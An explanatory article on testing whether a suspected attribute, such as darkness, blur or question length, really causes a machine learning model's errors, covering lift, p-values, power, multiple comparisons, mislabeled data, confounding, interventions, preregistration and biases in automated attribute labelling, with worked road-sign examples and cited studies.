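# Testing whether a suspected cause really explains a model's errors

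## What has to be ruled out before an attribute is blamed

Error analysis is the study of why a machine learning model gets particular cases wrong. People mostly do it by eye. They look through the failures, notice that many share a feature, such as darkness, blur or a long question, and blame that feature. The guess is sometimes right, but a shared feature alone is weak evidence of a cause, because any batch of failures has many features in common and the cases the model got right may have them too.

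In an invented example, a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) reads road signs. Its developers try it on a test set of 1,000 photographs that were not used in training, each labelled with the correct sign. It gets 110 wrong, an error rate of 11%. One developer suspects that darkness is to blame. The classifier gets 20 of the 100 photographs from night drives wrong (20%) and 90 of the 900 day photographs wrong (10%), so darkness appears to cause errors.

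Darkness may not be the cause. Most of the failures, 90 out of 110, are daylight pictures, so blaming darkness depends on comparing the failure rates for dark and daylight pictures, and those rates can differ for reasons unrelated to light.

### The vocabulary of a gap

An attribute is a property that an example has or lacks, or has to some degree, such as being taken at night. A slice is all the examples in a dataset that share a given attribute or combination of attributes. (Other authors write "subgroup" or "stratum"; Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* treats the words as largely interchangeable.) Lift is the error rate inside the slice minus the error rate outside it, here 20% minus 10%, or 10 percentage points. An error hypothesis is a claim that a model fails more often on a described group, or that it fails because of a named attribute. These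 claims are very different, and much bad error analysis consists of testing the first and reporting the second.

Almost any slice shows some lift by luck, so a statistical test is needed. The null hypothesis is the assumption under test, here that night has no bearing on the errors. If it holds, the 110 errors are scattered at random over the 1,000 photographs, and about 11 of them should fall on the night ones. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Here it is the probability that 20 or more errors fall on night photographs, which is roughly 0.004.

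That p-value does not mean that darkness matters with 99.6% certainty, or that there is a 0.4% chance that luck produced the gap. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misunderstandings of this sort in every group, including trained researchers. More important for error analysis, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the calculation rests on many assumptions besides the null hypothesis, including that nobody picked this result because its p-value was small. A tiny p-value indicates that the data fit the full set of assumptions badly, but not which assumption is at fault.

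Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real. Analysts commonly call a result statistically significant when its p-value is at most 0.05. With 100 night photographs and an 11% error rate under the null hypothesis, a significant result requires at least 17 errors. A classifier whose true night error rate is 20% makes that many about 81% of the time. With only ten night photographs, a significant result requires at least four errors, which the same classifier makes about 12% of the time, so the smaller test usually misses the weakness.

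### Four other explanations

Chance is the most familiar rival explanation, and it is harder to rule out in small groups. If there had been only ten night photographs, with two wrong, the error rate would still have been 20%, but a random ten photographs would do that badly about 30% of the time. This problem is common in medical datasets. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025), a study of heart-ultrasound models, had too few patients outside the white group for any difference by race or ethnicity to reach statistical significance. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compares two kinds of clinical model across patient subgroups. Of the 156 subgroups for which a minimum size could be computed, only 57 had adequate power, and the largest estimated difference was in a subgroup with substantial uncertainty.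 Such a result is expected because estimates vary most in small groups, which therefore tend to fill the top of a ranked list of slices.

An attribute is much more likely to match the errors by chance if the developer picked it after trying many others. Suppose the developer tried fifty attributes before settling on "night", and that each marked 100 photographs and none was related to the errors. The probability that at least one of them would mark 20 or more errors is about one in six, compared with four in a thousand for a single attribute named beforehand. A reader can't tell from the photographs how many attributes were tried. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, a statistical toolbox for this kind of analysis, therefore treat correction for multiple comparisons as a basic requirement, along with an estimate of the uncertainty in each group's score.

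Automated search increases the number of attempts. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) counts a combination of attributes as an error slice if it holds at least ten images and the model scores more than 20 points below its overall average on them. On photographs of five kinds of bear, it found 1,086 such slices for one classifier. Many of these are surely real weaknesses, and many overlap, but a slice can also meet the rule by chance. Under the same rule, a slice of ten road-sign photographs qualifies with four errors. Ten photographs picked at random would include four or more errors about 1.8% of the time, so a search through 5,000 slices of that size would find around 90 by chance alone.

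Some of the errors may also come from wrong labels, because the test counts a failure whenever the classifier disagrees with the label, even if the classifier is right. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured how much this matters on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs whose 50,000 validation images people have since relabelled twice. By the main relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. The share was 28% among the images that one ordinary classifier missed, and 61% among those that all 66 classifiers in one group missed. Other datasets have far fewer wrong labels (Guo puts the figure at 0.8% for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories), but the concern is that wrong labels are more common among the failures than in the dataset as a whole. If annotators had misread ten dark signs that the classifier read correctly, fixing those ten labels would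 bring the night error rate down to 10%, and the whole lift would vanish.

Attribute labels can also be wrong. For example, a rule that labels every photograph taken after 8 p.m. as "night" will mislabel many taken on bright June evenings.

Confounding also has to be ruled out. A confounder is another property that is linked to the attribute and itself affects errors, which makes the attribute look responsible. For example, night photographs might be blurrier, and the blur rather than the darkness might cause the errors. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) note in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* that differences in how well models perform on chest X-rays of men and women often come from correlated factors, such as tubes and lines visible in the image, rather than from sex itself. They contrast this with the direction of the X-ray beam. A beam that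 enters from the front magnifies the outline of the heart, which is a physical reason for a model to have difficulty detecting enlarged hearts.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, consider two groups that differ only in their mix of inputs, while the relation between input and correct answer is the same in both. Even the best possible predictor will generally score differently on the two groups overall, though equally well on cases with the same inputs. If night drives happen to pass more worn and half-hidden signs, the classifier can do worse at night even if darkness itself doesn't make it less accurate.

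### Three claims that sound alike

"The classifier fails because it is dark" can stand for any of three claims, and they need increasingly strong evidence.

| Claim | In the road-sign example | What the evidence must exclude | A decision it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group claim | The classifier fails more often on night photographs than on day photographs | Chance, selection, wrong labels | Warning users |
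| Adjusted claim | It still does among photographs that are alike in weather, camera and sharpness | Also the confounders someone has recorded | Choosing which photographs to collect |
| Intervention claim | Darkening a photograph and changing nothing else produces more errors | Also the confounders nobody has recorded | A repair aimed at darkness |

An intervention means changing the attribute while holding the rest of the input fixed, then measuring the errors again. In causal notation, P(Y | A = a) is the distribution of an outcome Y among cases that happen to have attribute value a, and P(Y | do(A = a)) is the distribution after somebody sets the attribute to a. *Differential Subgroup Discovery* (2026) shows that the two distributions differ when other features influence both the attribute and the outcome. They are the same within a subgroup where the attribute does not depend on those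 features. Careful adjustment can therefore stand in for an experiment, but it often falls short because the analyst has not measured the right features.

An attribute can cause errors even when the group claim is false. For example, darkness could cause errors, but if night photographs happened to show larger signs, the model might make no more errors on them than on day photographs.

In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object that many tools infer the cause of a group of errors by having an outside language model describe what the errors share. Such a description has no connection to how the classifier reached its answers. The researchers instead use concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-readable concepts and then compute the answer from those predictions. They overwrite one concept at a time and measure how much the answer changes. This is an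 intervention, but it acts on the model's intermediate step and works only for models built this way. It does not show whether a property of the photograph, such as darkness, caused the model to predict the concept wrongly.

Many decisions don't need the intervention claim. *Causal Pluralism in Medicine and its Implications for Clinical Practice* separates decisions that change a cause from decisions that only use a connection to predict, and discusses the old example of the barometer and the storm. A sailor can sensibly stay in port when the reading drops, although forcing the needle back up would not calm the sea. A warning that the sign reader is wrong twice as often at night is likewise useful whatever the reason for the gap, as long as future night photographs resemble the tested ones. Stanford AI Lab similarly argues that a diagnostic model that does worse on younger patients probably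 should not be used in a children's hospital.

Collecting data is an intermediate case. Chen and colleagues retrained a bear classifier with 500 extra images. Its accuracy rose from 0.780 to 0.839 when the images came from its weakest slices, and to 0.817 when they were chosen at random. Targeting therefore helped without any proof of cause, but more than half of the gain came from having more data of any kind. The adjusted claim is useful because it shows which night photographs to buy. If blur is the real cause of the errors, a thousand sharp night photographs taken with a tripod will help little.

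A wrong diagnosis does the most harm when it guides a repair. Brightening dark pictures helps only if darkness misleads the classifier, and a narrow fix can reduce accuracy on other images. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 20 images of white, sitting teddy bears, accuracy on that slice rose from 0.500 to 0.875, but accuracy on images from unrelated error slices fell from 0.829 to 0.791.

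### Where the suspicions come from

The oldest way to find a suspected cause is to have a person read through the model's errors. This is slow, and Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) warn in *Domino* that it invites confirmation bias. Someone who already suspects that the model fails on dark images, for example, will notice the dark images among the errors.

Metadata, the information stored with each example, such as the time of a photograph or the age of a patient, provides a list of attributes, but only those somebody thought to record. Bissoto and colleagues used a chest X-ray dataset with more than 80 recorded factors. The model's accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across the usual groups, and from 0.61 to 0.92 across groups found by a clustering program. Part of that wider spread reflects how common the disease was in each group. The worst group is also suspect because the program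 used the model's own predictions to form the groups, and this one stood out because the model predicted disease for nearly everyone in it. That pattern describes the errors well but doesn't explain why the model made them.

A slice discovery algorithm searches a dataset for groups of similar examples on which a model often fails. Many later algorithms follow the design of Domino, from 2022. Domino turns each image into a list of numbers using a model trained on pictures and text together, so that an image and a fitting description get similar lists. It then groups images that have similar lists, correct labels and predicted labels, so that similar mistakes end up together. Finally, it searches a large set of phrases for the one closest to what distinguishes each group from the rest of its class. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 problems with known weak slices and recovered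 36% of the slices. Newer methods do better on some tests, but the groups can still be hard for users to interpret.

HiBug2 names the attributes before looking for failures. A language model that can also read images compares pairs of pictures, lists how they differ, and proposes features likely to make two categories hard to tell apart. It then tags every image, and a program searches for combinations of tags where failures are common. The search found that BLIP, a public image-and-text model, tends to mistake black bears for sloth bears when something man-made, such as a zoo fence, is in view. The fence may cause the error, but zoo bears may also differ from wild ones in pose, distance and lighting, and the tags alone cannot show which of these is responsible.

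Language models can suggest many plausible causes of error, which makes it more important to rule some out. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had a language model write full descriptions of conditions that might cause errors in programs that locate objects in pictures. It then scored how well each object fitted each description and checked whether errors rose with the score. They did not rise consistently for "very distant cars", although distance sounds at least as likely a cause as darkness. For cars largely hidden by trees, there were too few examples to decide.

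## Stating the hypothesis and choosing what to compare

Testing the claim that a model is "bad on long questions" requires defining "long", deciding what counts as a wrong answer, and choosing which questions to compare the long ones with. A testable version is that, on this dataset, the model gets questions of more than 20 words wrong at least five percentage points more often than shorter ones. Two people who test this version on the same data will calculate the same difference in error rates.

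### A rule that somebody else can apply

In *Errudite*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) set out three principles for error analysis. The analyst should define a suspected cause precisely enough for others to reproduce, apply the definition to the whole dataset instead of a handful of errors, and test the cause by changing the input. Their software, also called Errudite, takes a short query (such as question length above 20) and returns every matching example with the error rate. They also surveyed ten papers that analysed errors by hand and found samples of 50 to 200 errors, 85.5 on average, which often covered less than 5% of the errors the model had made. In a sample of 50, a category that makes up 20% of all errors could easily come out as 10% or 30%.

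Vague category definitions were a bigger problem than small samples. Wu and colleagues asked ten people with experience of reading-comprehension models to reproduce error categories from a 2016 paper, which were based on 50 errors sorted by hand. The model was BiDAF, which answers a question by picking out a stretch of text from a Wikipedia paragraph. One category covered answers with imprecise boundaries, a few words too long or too short. The participants rated the accuracy of their own versions of this category at 4.8 out of 5, but their groups ranged from 13.8% to 45.2% of all BiDAF's errors. One participant allowed the answer to be off by up to two words at each end, which caught 22.1% of the errors. Another required a high overlap in words with the correct answer, which caught 13.8%. Both are reasonable readings of the original description, and nobody would have noticed the difference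 without the written queries.

Language models now do much of this sorting, and their results also depend on the wording. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, used one model to sort the errors that twelve models made on school mathematics problems in eleven languages. One category, "compositional collapse", was for answers that pick up a necessary part of the problem and later drop or misuse it. Half of the failures fitted more than one category, and the program gave each failure the first label that matched. Depending on the order of the checks, compositional collapse accounted for between 26.4% and 76.4% of failures.

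Beesetty also measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Pairs of native speakers, working separately from a short definition and one example, reached 0.659 on whether an answer showed collapse. The sorting model's agreement with either person was 0.094 or less. When Beesetty gave the same model the human instructions word for word, its agreement with the second group of speakers rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the same answers. The two sets of instructions differed in four ways, so it isn't clear which differences mattered. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) also reports low initial agreement, about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of borderline cases and inconsistent readings of the finer failure types.

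Beesetty recommends reporting how often the categories overlap and rerunning the sort in a different order. When testing a single suspicion, it is simpler to ask a yes-or-no question about that attribute alone, so that no other label can take its place.

### Why the correct answers count

A precise rule still misleads an analyst who applies it only to the failures. Night photographs make up 18% of the road-sign classifier's errors (20 of 110), which is uninformative until one knows that they make up 10% of all the photographs. Dividing the first share by the second gives 1.8, which is also the night error rate divided by the overall error rate (20% over 11%). The two ratios are always equal:

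P(attribute | error) / P(attribute) = P(error | attribute) / P(error)

An analyst who has already labelled the failures therefore needs only the attribute's share of the whole dataset, which they can estimate from a random sample.

Current practice often skips this step. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) describes formal error analysis as manually examining the cases where the system's output differs from the annotation. It also advises testing whether errors correlate with input length or prompt wording, which is impossible without the correct cases. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) had a language model find the first major mistake in each of about 7,000 failed answers, from 83 models on 35 datasets, and sorted the mistakes into 17 categories ranked by frequency. The inventory is useful, but because it counts only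 failures, it can't show which flaws are more common in wrong answers than in right ones.

Examining only failures can change the diagnosis. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied debates in which several language models discuss a question before answering. It examined 3,211 failed debates and 500 that ended correctly, and 91.2% of the correct ones contained at least one error. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of the successes and 35% of the failures, so someone who read only the failures might well have blamed bad reasoning. The models held on to a wrong framing of the question in 8% of the successes and 60% of the failures.

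Some of that second gap is probably built into the comparison, because a debate that ends correctly can hardly have kept a wrong framing to the end. The labelling prompts also differed. The prompt for failed debates presupposed a failure, while the prompt for successful ones hid the outcome. Pitre and colleagues therefore interpret only the large gaps.

Even with both groups in hand, it is easy to misread shares as failure rates. In *Gym-Anything* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate ordinary software, the agent abandoned the graphical interface for another tool in 38% of 2,280 failed runs and 19% of 701 successful ones. Twice as common among failures sounds like twice the risk. Turned around, the same figures give a failure rate of about 87% for runs with such a switch and 71% for runs without, a lift of some 15 points. (An agent may also switch tools because it is already in trouble.)

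### The distractor example

Four of the ten participants in Wu and colleagues' study independently suspected that BiDAF was good at identifying the kind of answer a question calls for, such as a person or a date, but prone to choosing a wrong answer of the same kind. For example, when asked who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who*, it chose John Debney, whose arrangement dates from 1996, instead of Murray Gold, who is named in the same paragraph.

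Wu and colleagues wrote the distraction hypothesis as a query with four conditions: the correct answer is a named entity (a person, date, number, place and so on), the paragraph contains others of the same type, BiDAF's answer is also of that type, and BiDAF's answer is entirely wrong. The query returned 192 errors, 5.7% of BiDAF's total, and every one looks like a case of distraction. They then counted the correct answers at each step of the query.

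| Questions included | Answered exactly right |
|---|---|
| All questions | 68% |
| The correct answer is a named entity | 80% |
| The paragraph also contains others of the same type | 79% |
| BiDAF's answer is also of that type | 88% |

BiDAF's accuracy on questions with distractors is above its overall average and only one point below its accuracy on entity questions in general. Participants who had believed the hypothesis rejected or revised it after building groups like these. The 88% deserves less weight than the other figures because the last condition was bound to raise accuracy. An exactly right answer is nearly always of the right type, so that condition removes almost nothing except errors.

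Wu and colleagues then replaced BiDAF's wrong answer with a meaningless "#" in each of the 192 paragraphs and ran the model again. It answered 91 questions correctly (which they report as 48%). In 56 it gave a different wrong answer, almost always another distractor, and in the other 45 it chose the same spot again, including the "#".

So distractors barely lower accuracy, yet removing one corrects nearly half of these errors. Both results can be true because comparing accuracies measures how much more often the model fails when the attribute is present, while the edit tests whether BiDAF would have answered particular questions correctly without the distractor, given that it got them wrong with it. BiDAF made roughly 3,400 errors on some 10,500 questions, so correcting 91 of them would raise its overall accuracy by less than one point. Likewise, if darkness explains the entire gap in the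 road-sign example, it adds a net ten errors to the night photographs, but we can't tell from the lift which ten.

The edit also has a weakness, because deleting a wrong answer gives the model a second try, which would probably correct some errors that have nothing to do with distractors. The edit shows that BiDAF's mistake depended on the name "John Debney", but not that BiDAF chose the name because it was a person's.

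Editing the text can also provide evidence against a cause that looks obvious. BiDAF's software treated a range such as "1641-1679" as a single word, which seemed to explain 26 errors. A rule that put spaces around the dash applied to 13 of those errors and corrected four of them.

### The comparison group

The one-point difference between 80% and 79% is less reassuring than it looks, because the questions with distractors are themselves part of the group they are set against. For a slice that makes up a share *s* of a dataset,

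slice error rate − overall error rate = (1 − *s*) × lift

In the road-sign data *s* is 0.1, so a lift of 10 points becomes a gap of 9 (20% against 11%), and the difference hardly matters. But Wikipedia paragraphs are full of names and dates, so the share of entity questions with distractors could be much higher. The case against the distractor hypothesis depends on that share. If 90% of the entity questions had distractors, a one-point gap would mean a lift of 10 points, with 89% accuracy on the questions without distractors. If half the entity questions had them, the same gap would mean a lift of 2 points.

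Researchers differ on what to compare a slice with. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) compares it with the whole population, and *Distributionally robust self-supervised learning for tabular data* (2024) with all examples that have the same correct answer, or class. Both comparison groups include the slice itself, so a large slice makes the gap look smaller. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) avoids this by comparing examples in one class that have the attribute with those in the same class that lack it.

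Holding the class fixed can change the conclusion entirely. Suppose speed-limit signs are hard to read at any hour, and the night drives happened to pass more of them:

| Type of sign | Night photographs wrong | Day photographs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 18 of 60 (30%) | 54 of 180 (30%) |
| All others | 2 of 40 (5%) | 36 of 720 (5%) |
| Total | 20 of 100 (20%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |

The lift is 10 points overall and zero for each type of sign. The overall lift in the bottom row is enough to justify a warning to drivers, but a claim that the classifier reads a given sign worse in the dark needs evidence from the rows above, which show the lift for each type.

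This can happen in real data too. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial language model, 160 questions about linked tables. Some questions needed a long chain of lookups, and some tables contained distractor rows with the same or similar names. Questions with both features had an error rate of 62.5%, against 27.5% for the rest of the data, and this lift of 35 points passed all of the study's checks. But the published rates imply that long-chain questions without distractors had an error rate of 67.5%, five points higher than questions with both features, so the lift is not evidence that distractors make long chains harder. Repantis and colleagues warn that confirming a pattern for a combination of attributes does not show that the attributes reinforce each other.

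Coding agents are programs in which a language model edits and tests software. Whether their failed runs are longer or shorter than their successful ones depends on which runs are compared. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reported that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer, depending on the agent and the benchmark. But harder tasks can produce both longer runs and more failures. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 tasks, so they could compare failed and successful runs on the same task. In that comparison, failed runs tended to be shorter. Differences between agents could still affect this result, because the better agents may take more steps. The comparison also covers only the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't.

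### The smallest gap worth acting on

A gap can be real but too small to matter. If the developers had tested 10,000 night and 90,000 day photographs and found error rates of 11% and 10%, the p-value would be about 0.002, but night would account for only 100 extra errors in 100,000 photographs. It helps to choose beforehand the smallest gap that would change a decision. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* includes such a minimum in its definition of an error slice, and Repantis and colleagues report a pattern only if the error rates differ by at least ten percentage points on held-out data.

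The ten-point minimum is a convention and doesn't suit every model. Zhang and colleagues argue that error rates vary so much between patterns that fixed thresholds are hard to choose and often unreliable. If a classifier is wrong 2% of the time, an attribute that raises the rate to 8% quadruples it but still falls short of the minimum. The number of extra errors, which is the size of the slice times the lift, is often a better guide to what a repair is worth. For the night photographs, it is 100 × 0.10, or ten errors out of 110.

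If the minimum is ten points and is also used as the pass mark, then when the true gap is exactly ten points, the observed gap will fall below it about half the time, however large the dataset. The pass mark should therefore be somewhat below the gap the analyst most wants to catch.

### What to fix before looking at the errors

An analyst who has already seen the errors can bias the result through any of these choices, often without meaning to. Trying five cutoffs for "long" and reporting the best one raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to as much as 23%. Repantis and colleagues prevent this by cutting at the median question length, which they compute without looking at the errors and apply unchanged to the held-out data. Any errors they read to come up with attributes must come from a separate set of examples. However, if length causes trouble only from 60 words and the median is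 12, most of the "long" questions will be harmless and will shrink the measured gap between long and short questions.

In the plan for the road signs, "night" means that the sun was below the horizon at the recorded time and place. An error is any answer other than the labelled sign. The analysis leaves out photographs with no recorded time. The developers will compare night photographs with day photographs of the same type of sign. They expect more errors at night, will run one named test, and will not act on a gap of less than five points.

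Writing the plan down matters because criteria stated in ordinary language are easy to reword after an inconvenient result, a danger that *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) singles out. Its researchers put their predictions, pass marks, exact prompts and scoring scripts under version control before generating any data, so that any later change would be visible. For *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), the researchers publicly registered their datasets, settings, exclusion rules and thresholds in March 2026, then ran the analysis on models released afterwards, which they could not have tried in advance.

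Predictions made this way sometimes fail. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) studied what language models say about themselves. Before scoring the test data, the researchers recorded the direction and size of the result they expected for each main claim, along with the text they would publish if the claim failed. They had already seen results on development data, and they scored the test data once. Nine of the thirteen predictions held exactly as written.

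## Deciding which examples have the attribute and which are errors

The road-sign plan defines night by the position of the sun, which a program can compute from each photograph's recorded time and place. Most suspected causes, such as a blurred picture or a worn sign, have no such data recorded with the example. A person or a program therefore has to label every example, and some labels will be wrong. Those mistakes can hide a real lift or create a false one, depending on which examples are mislabeled.

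### Four sources of attribute labels

Metadata takes the least work to obtain and is usually accurate about what it records, but it may record only a stand-in for the attribute. For example, the time of a photograph determines the height of the sun but not the brightness of a sign, which can be greater under a street lamp at night than in a forest at noon.

Human annotators can label almost anything that someone can describe, but they work slowly. For one benchmark, annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects in about 12,000 images to 42 descriptions. People also struggle with many of the images that software can't label reliably. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) left small pedestrians out of its tests on street scenes, partly because neither people nor programs could reliably label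 figures with so little detail. Leaving them out changes what the tests measure, because the pedestrians a detector misses are often small.

Image-text similarity is a fast way to label images. A model such as OpenAI's CLIP from 2021, the kind behind Domino, turns both images and text into lists of numbers. A program can then label a photograph "blurry" if its list is closer to the list for "blurry" than to the list for "sharp". Vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and generate an answer, are slower but can handle relations, such as whether a person is blocking the view of a bicycle. Chen and colleagues used one to assign HiBug2's tags.

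Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of model by checking the ten images that each ranked highest for a known weakness. Of those images, 51% belonged to the weakness with SigLIP, a similarity model from 2023, compared with 69% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model from 2025, and 71% with GPT-4o, from 2024. SigLIP scored a thousand images in 0.1 seconds once it had encoded them, while Qwen took ten seconds and GPT-4o took five minutes. Newer models probably do better, but an analyst still has to measure by how much on the attribute in question.

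### How random mistakes shrink a real effect

An analyst can audit the program's labels by having a person label a random sample by hand and comparing the two sets of labels. Sensitivity is the share of examples with the attribute that the program flags. Specificity is the share of examples without the attribute that it leaves unflagged.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 examples have an attribute, and the model gets 30% of them wrong and 10% of the other 800. A program labels the examples with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and its mistakes are independent of the model's. It correctly flags 160 of the 200 and wrongly flags 80 of the 800. The flagged group then contains 48 + 8 = 56 errors in 240 examples (23.3%), and the unflagged group contains 12 + 72 = 84 errors in 760 (11.1%). The measured difference in error rate is about 12 points instead of the true 20, because the flagged group includes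 examples without the attribute and the unflagged group includes examples with it.

For random mistakes of this kind,

measured lift = true lift × (*a* + *b* − 1)

where *a* is the share of flagged examples that really have the attribute and *b* is the share of unflagged examples that really lack it. Here *a* is 160/240 and *b* is 720/760, which makes the factor 0.61. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, *a* and *b* depend on how common the attribute is, and the same program does more damage when the attribute is rare. If it had labelled the road-sign photographs, of which only 100 in 1,000 show night, the factor would be 0.45. The 10-point lift would appear as 4.5 points, and the developers, who had agreed to ignore any gap under five, would drop a correct hypothesis.

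Gannamaneni and colleagues estimated *a* and *b* for CLIP by checking 60 images by hand for each attribute value, in three datasets of road and railway scenes. Their figures for blur imply very different amounts of shrinkage.

| Dataset | Flagged images that were blurred | Unflagged images that were sharp | Share of a true lift that would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100k | 71% | 48% | 19% |
| Cityscapes | 63% | 95% | 58% |
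| RailSem19 | 87% | 84% | 71% |

If blur raised a detector's error rate on BDD100k by 20 points, the measured increase would be about four points. The same model labelled gender well in all three datasets, so a good audit result for one attribute is no evidence that the model labels another well. Because the sample was only 60 images, the true figure behind that 71% could be anywhere from roughly 60% to 80%.

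In principle, dividing the measured lift by the factor undoes the shrinkage. Gannamaneni and colleagues tried an equivalent correction on CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes, so they could compare the result with error rates based on those labels. The model under test had to recognise that each photograph showed a person. By CelebA's labels, it failed on 69% of the women in hats. With CLIP's labels the rate appeared to be 38%, because CLIP put 7,393 photographs into a slice that should have held 2,947. The correction raised the estimate to 61%.

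The correction worked less well on the other slices. Of the seven slices the researchers list, the corrected estimate was closer to the true rate than the uncorrected one in five, and too high in six. For people with a hat and no beard, the true rate was 51%, the uncorrected estimate 33% and the corrected one 69%, so both estimates were off by 18 percentage points. The correction did remove one false lead. People with hats and pale skin were the worst slice according to the raw CLIP labels, but CLIP recognises pale skin so badly that its labels hardly separate people with it from people without it. The method discards slices where the factor is close to zero, so it dropped this one.

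### How mistakes tied to difficulty create an effect

The correction assumes that the labelling program's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. This assumption will often be wrong, because a bad photograph is hard for both the program and the model.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 images of signs are blurred, and the model gets 40% of the blurred ones wrong and 5% of the clear ones. The sign has a sticker on it in 20% of the blurred images and 20% of the clear ones. The stickers don't affect the model, so its error rate is 12% with or without them. The labelling program finds every sticker, but among images without one, it wrongly labels half of the blurred images and 5% of the clear ones as having a sticker.

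| | Flagged as having a sticker | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred images (40% wrong) | 120 | 80 |
| Clear images (5% wrong) | 192 | 608 |
| Error rate | 18.5% | 9.1% |

The result is a lift of more than nine points for an attribute that has no effect. An ordinary audit would not reveal the problem, since it would show a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 86%. Dividing by the correction factor would make the problem worse by raising the false lift to nearly fifteen points.

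A better audit checks the images the model got wrong separately from those it got right. Among images without a sticker, the program wrongly flags 35% of the model's errors but only 11% of its correct answers. A difference like that suggests the measured lift can't be trusted. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that the two kinds of mistake were not always independent in their experiments. Their full formula has terms for the dependence, but they left them out in practice because estimating them takes so much human labelling.

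### GH-ESD: a score in place of a label

Blur and occlusion come in degrees, and a yes-or-no label discards the degree. GH-ESD, from Zhang and colleagues at Apple, keeps it by using a score. A vision-language model receives the image, the coordinates of a box around the object, and an instruction to answer yes if the region matches a description such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", and otherwise no. Before such a model produces a word, it computes a number (a logit) for every word it could produce. GH-ESD takes the logits for yes and no and computes

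score = exp(*z*_yes) / (exp(*z*_yes) + exp(*z*_no))

A score of 0.9 means the model gives "yes" nine times the probability of "no". In a small comparison, this score worked much better than asking the model to write a number (0.47 against 0.23 on a measure of average precision) or letting it answer "not sure" (0.18). Still, the score measures the model's confidence that the description fits, which is not quite the strength of the attribute, since a model can be certain that a bicycle is slightly hidden.

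To check whether errors rise with the score, GH-ESD drops every object that scores 0.5 or less and sorts the rest by score. It then slides a window along the sorted list, skips windows with too few objects (fewer than five, for example), and fits a straight line to errors against scores in each remaining window. It accepts the hypothesis if the slope in any window exceeds 0.2. A slope of 0.2 across the whole range from 0.5 to 1 would mean the error rate rises by ten percentage points.

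Taking the steepest slope over many windows makes false positives more likely, just as trying many attributes does. Short windows are the worst, because the scores inside them barely differ. For example, if five neighbouring objects score 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, and the detector misses only the last, the fitted slope is 20, a hundred times the threshold. If errors fell at random on 10% of objects, a window like this would pass about 16% of the time, and at least one of 20 separate windows would pass about 97% of the time.

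The windows in the actual experiments may have been much longer, because the slopes that Zhang and colleagues report for one hypothesis are around 1. Longer windows would reduce the problem but not remove it. Even a single line fitted to 100 objects, with scores spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 and the same 10% error rate, would have a slope above 0.2 by chance about one time in six. The researchers don't report how large the steepest slope tends to be when the hypothesis is false, so the threshold's false-positive rate is unknown. A permutation test could estimate it by shuffling the errors among the objects many times and recording the steepest slope each time.

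Zhang and colleagues also tried a version using Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how consistently one quantity rises with another. They accepted a hypothesis if the correlation was at least 0.5 and the p-value was below 0.05. Because only the order of the scores matters, tiny gaps between them can't inflate the result. The two versions did almost equally well on F1, which is higher when more of the right hypotheses and fewer wrong ones are accepted. The slope scored 0.77 and Spearman 0.78. The Spearman results also remained stable after a standard correction for testing many hypotheses. Spearman is therefore the better choice where errors are common, but the 0.5 threshold is very strict where they are rare. If each object is simply right or wrong and fewer than about 9% are wrong, the correlation can't reach 0.5 even when every error has a higher score than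 every correct answer.

The benchmark contains 21 weaknesses of object detectors that three experienced researchers had defined by studying real errors. For each weakness, Zhang and colleagues took the ten highest-scoring objects in the best-matching slice and counted how many belonged to it. The main result is that an average of 73% belonged with GH-ESD, compared with 63% with HiBug2, the strongest rival, which combines tags. With twenty objects, the figures were 66% and 53%. More than a quarter of GH-ESD's labels were therefore wrong even among the ten objects it scored highest. Its accuracy also varied by weakness, from all ten objects correct for five weaknesses to only two correct for strollers that detectors mistake for bicycles.

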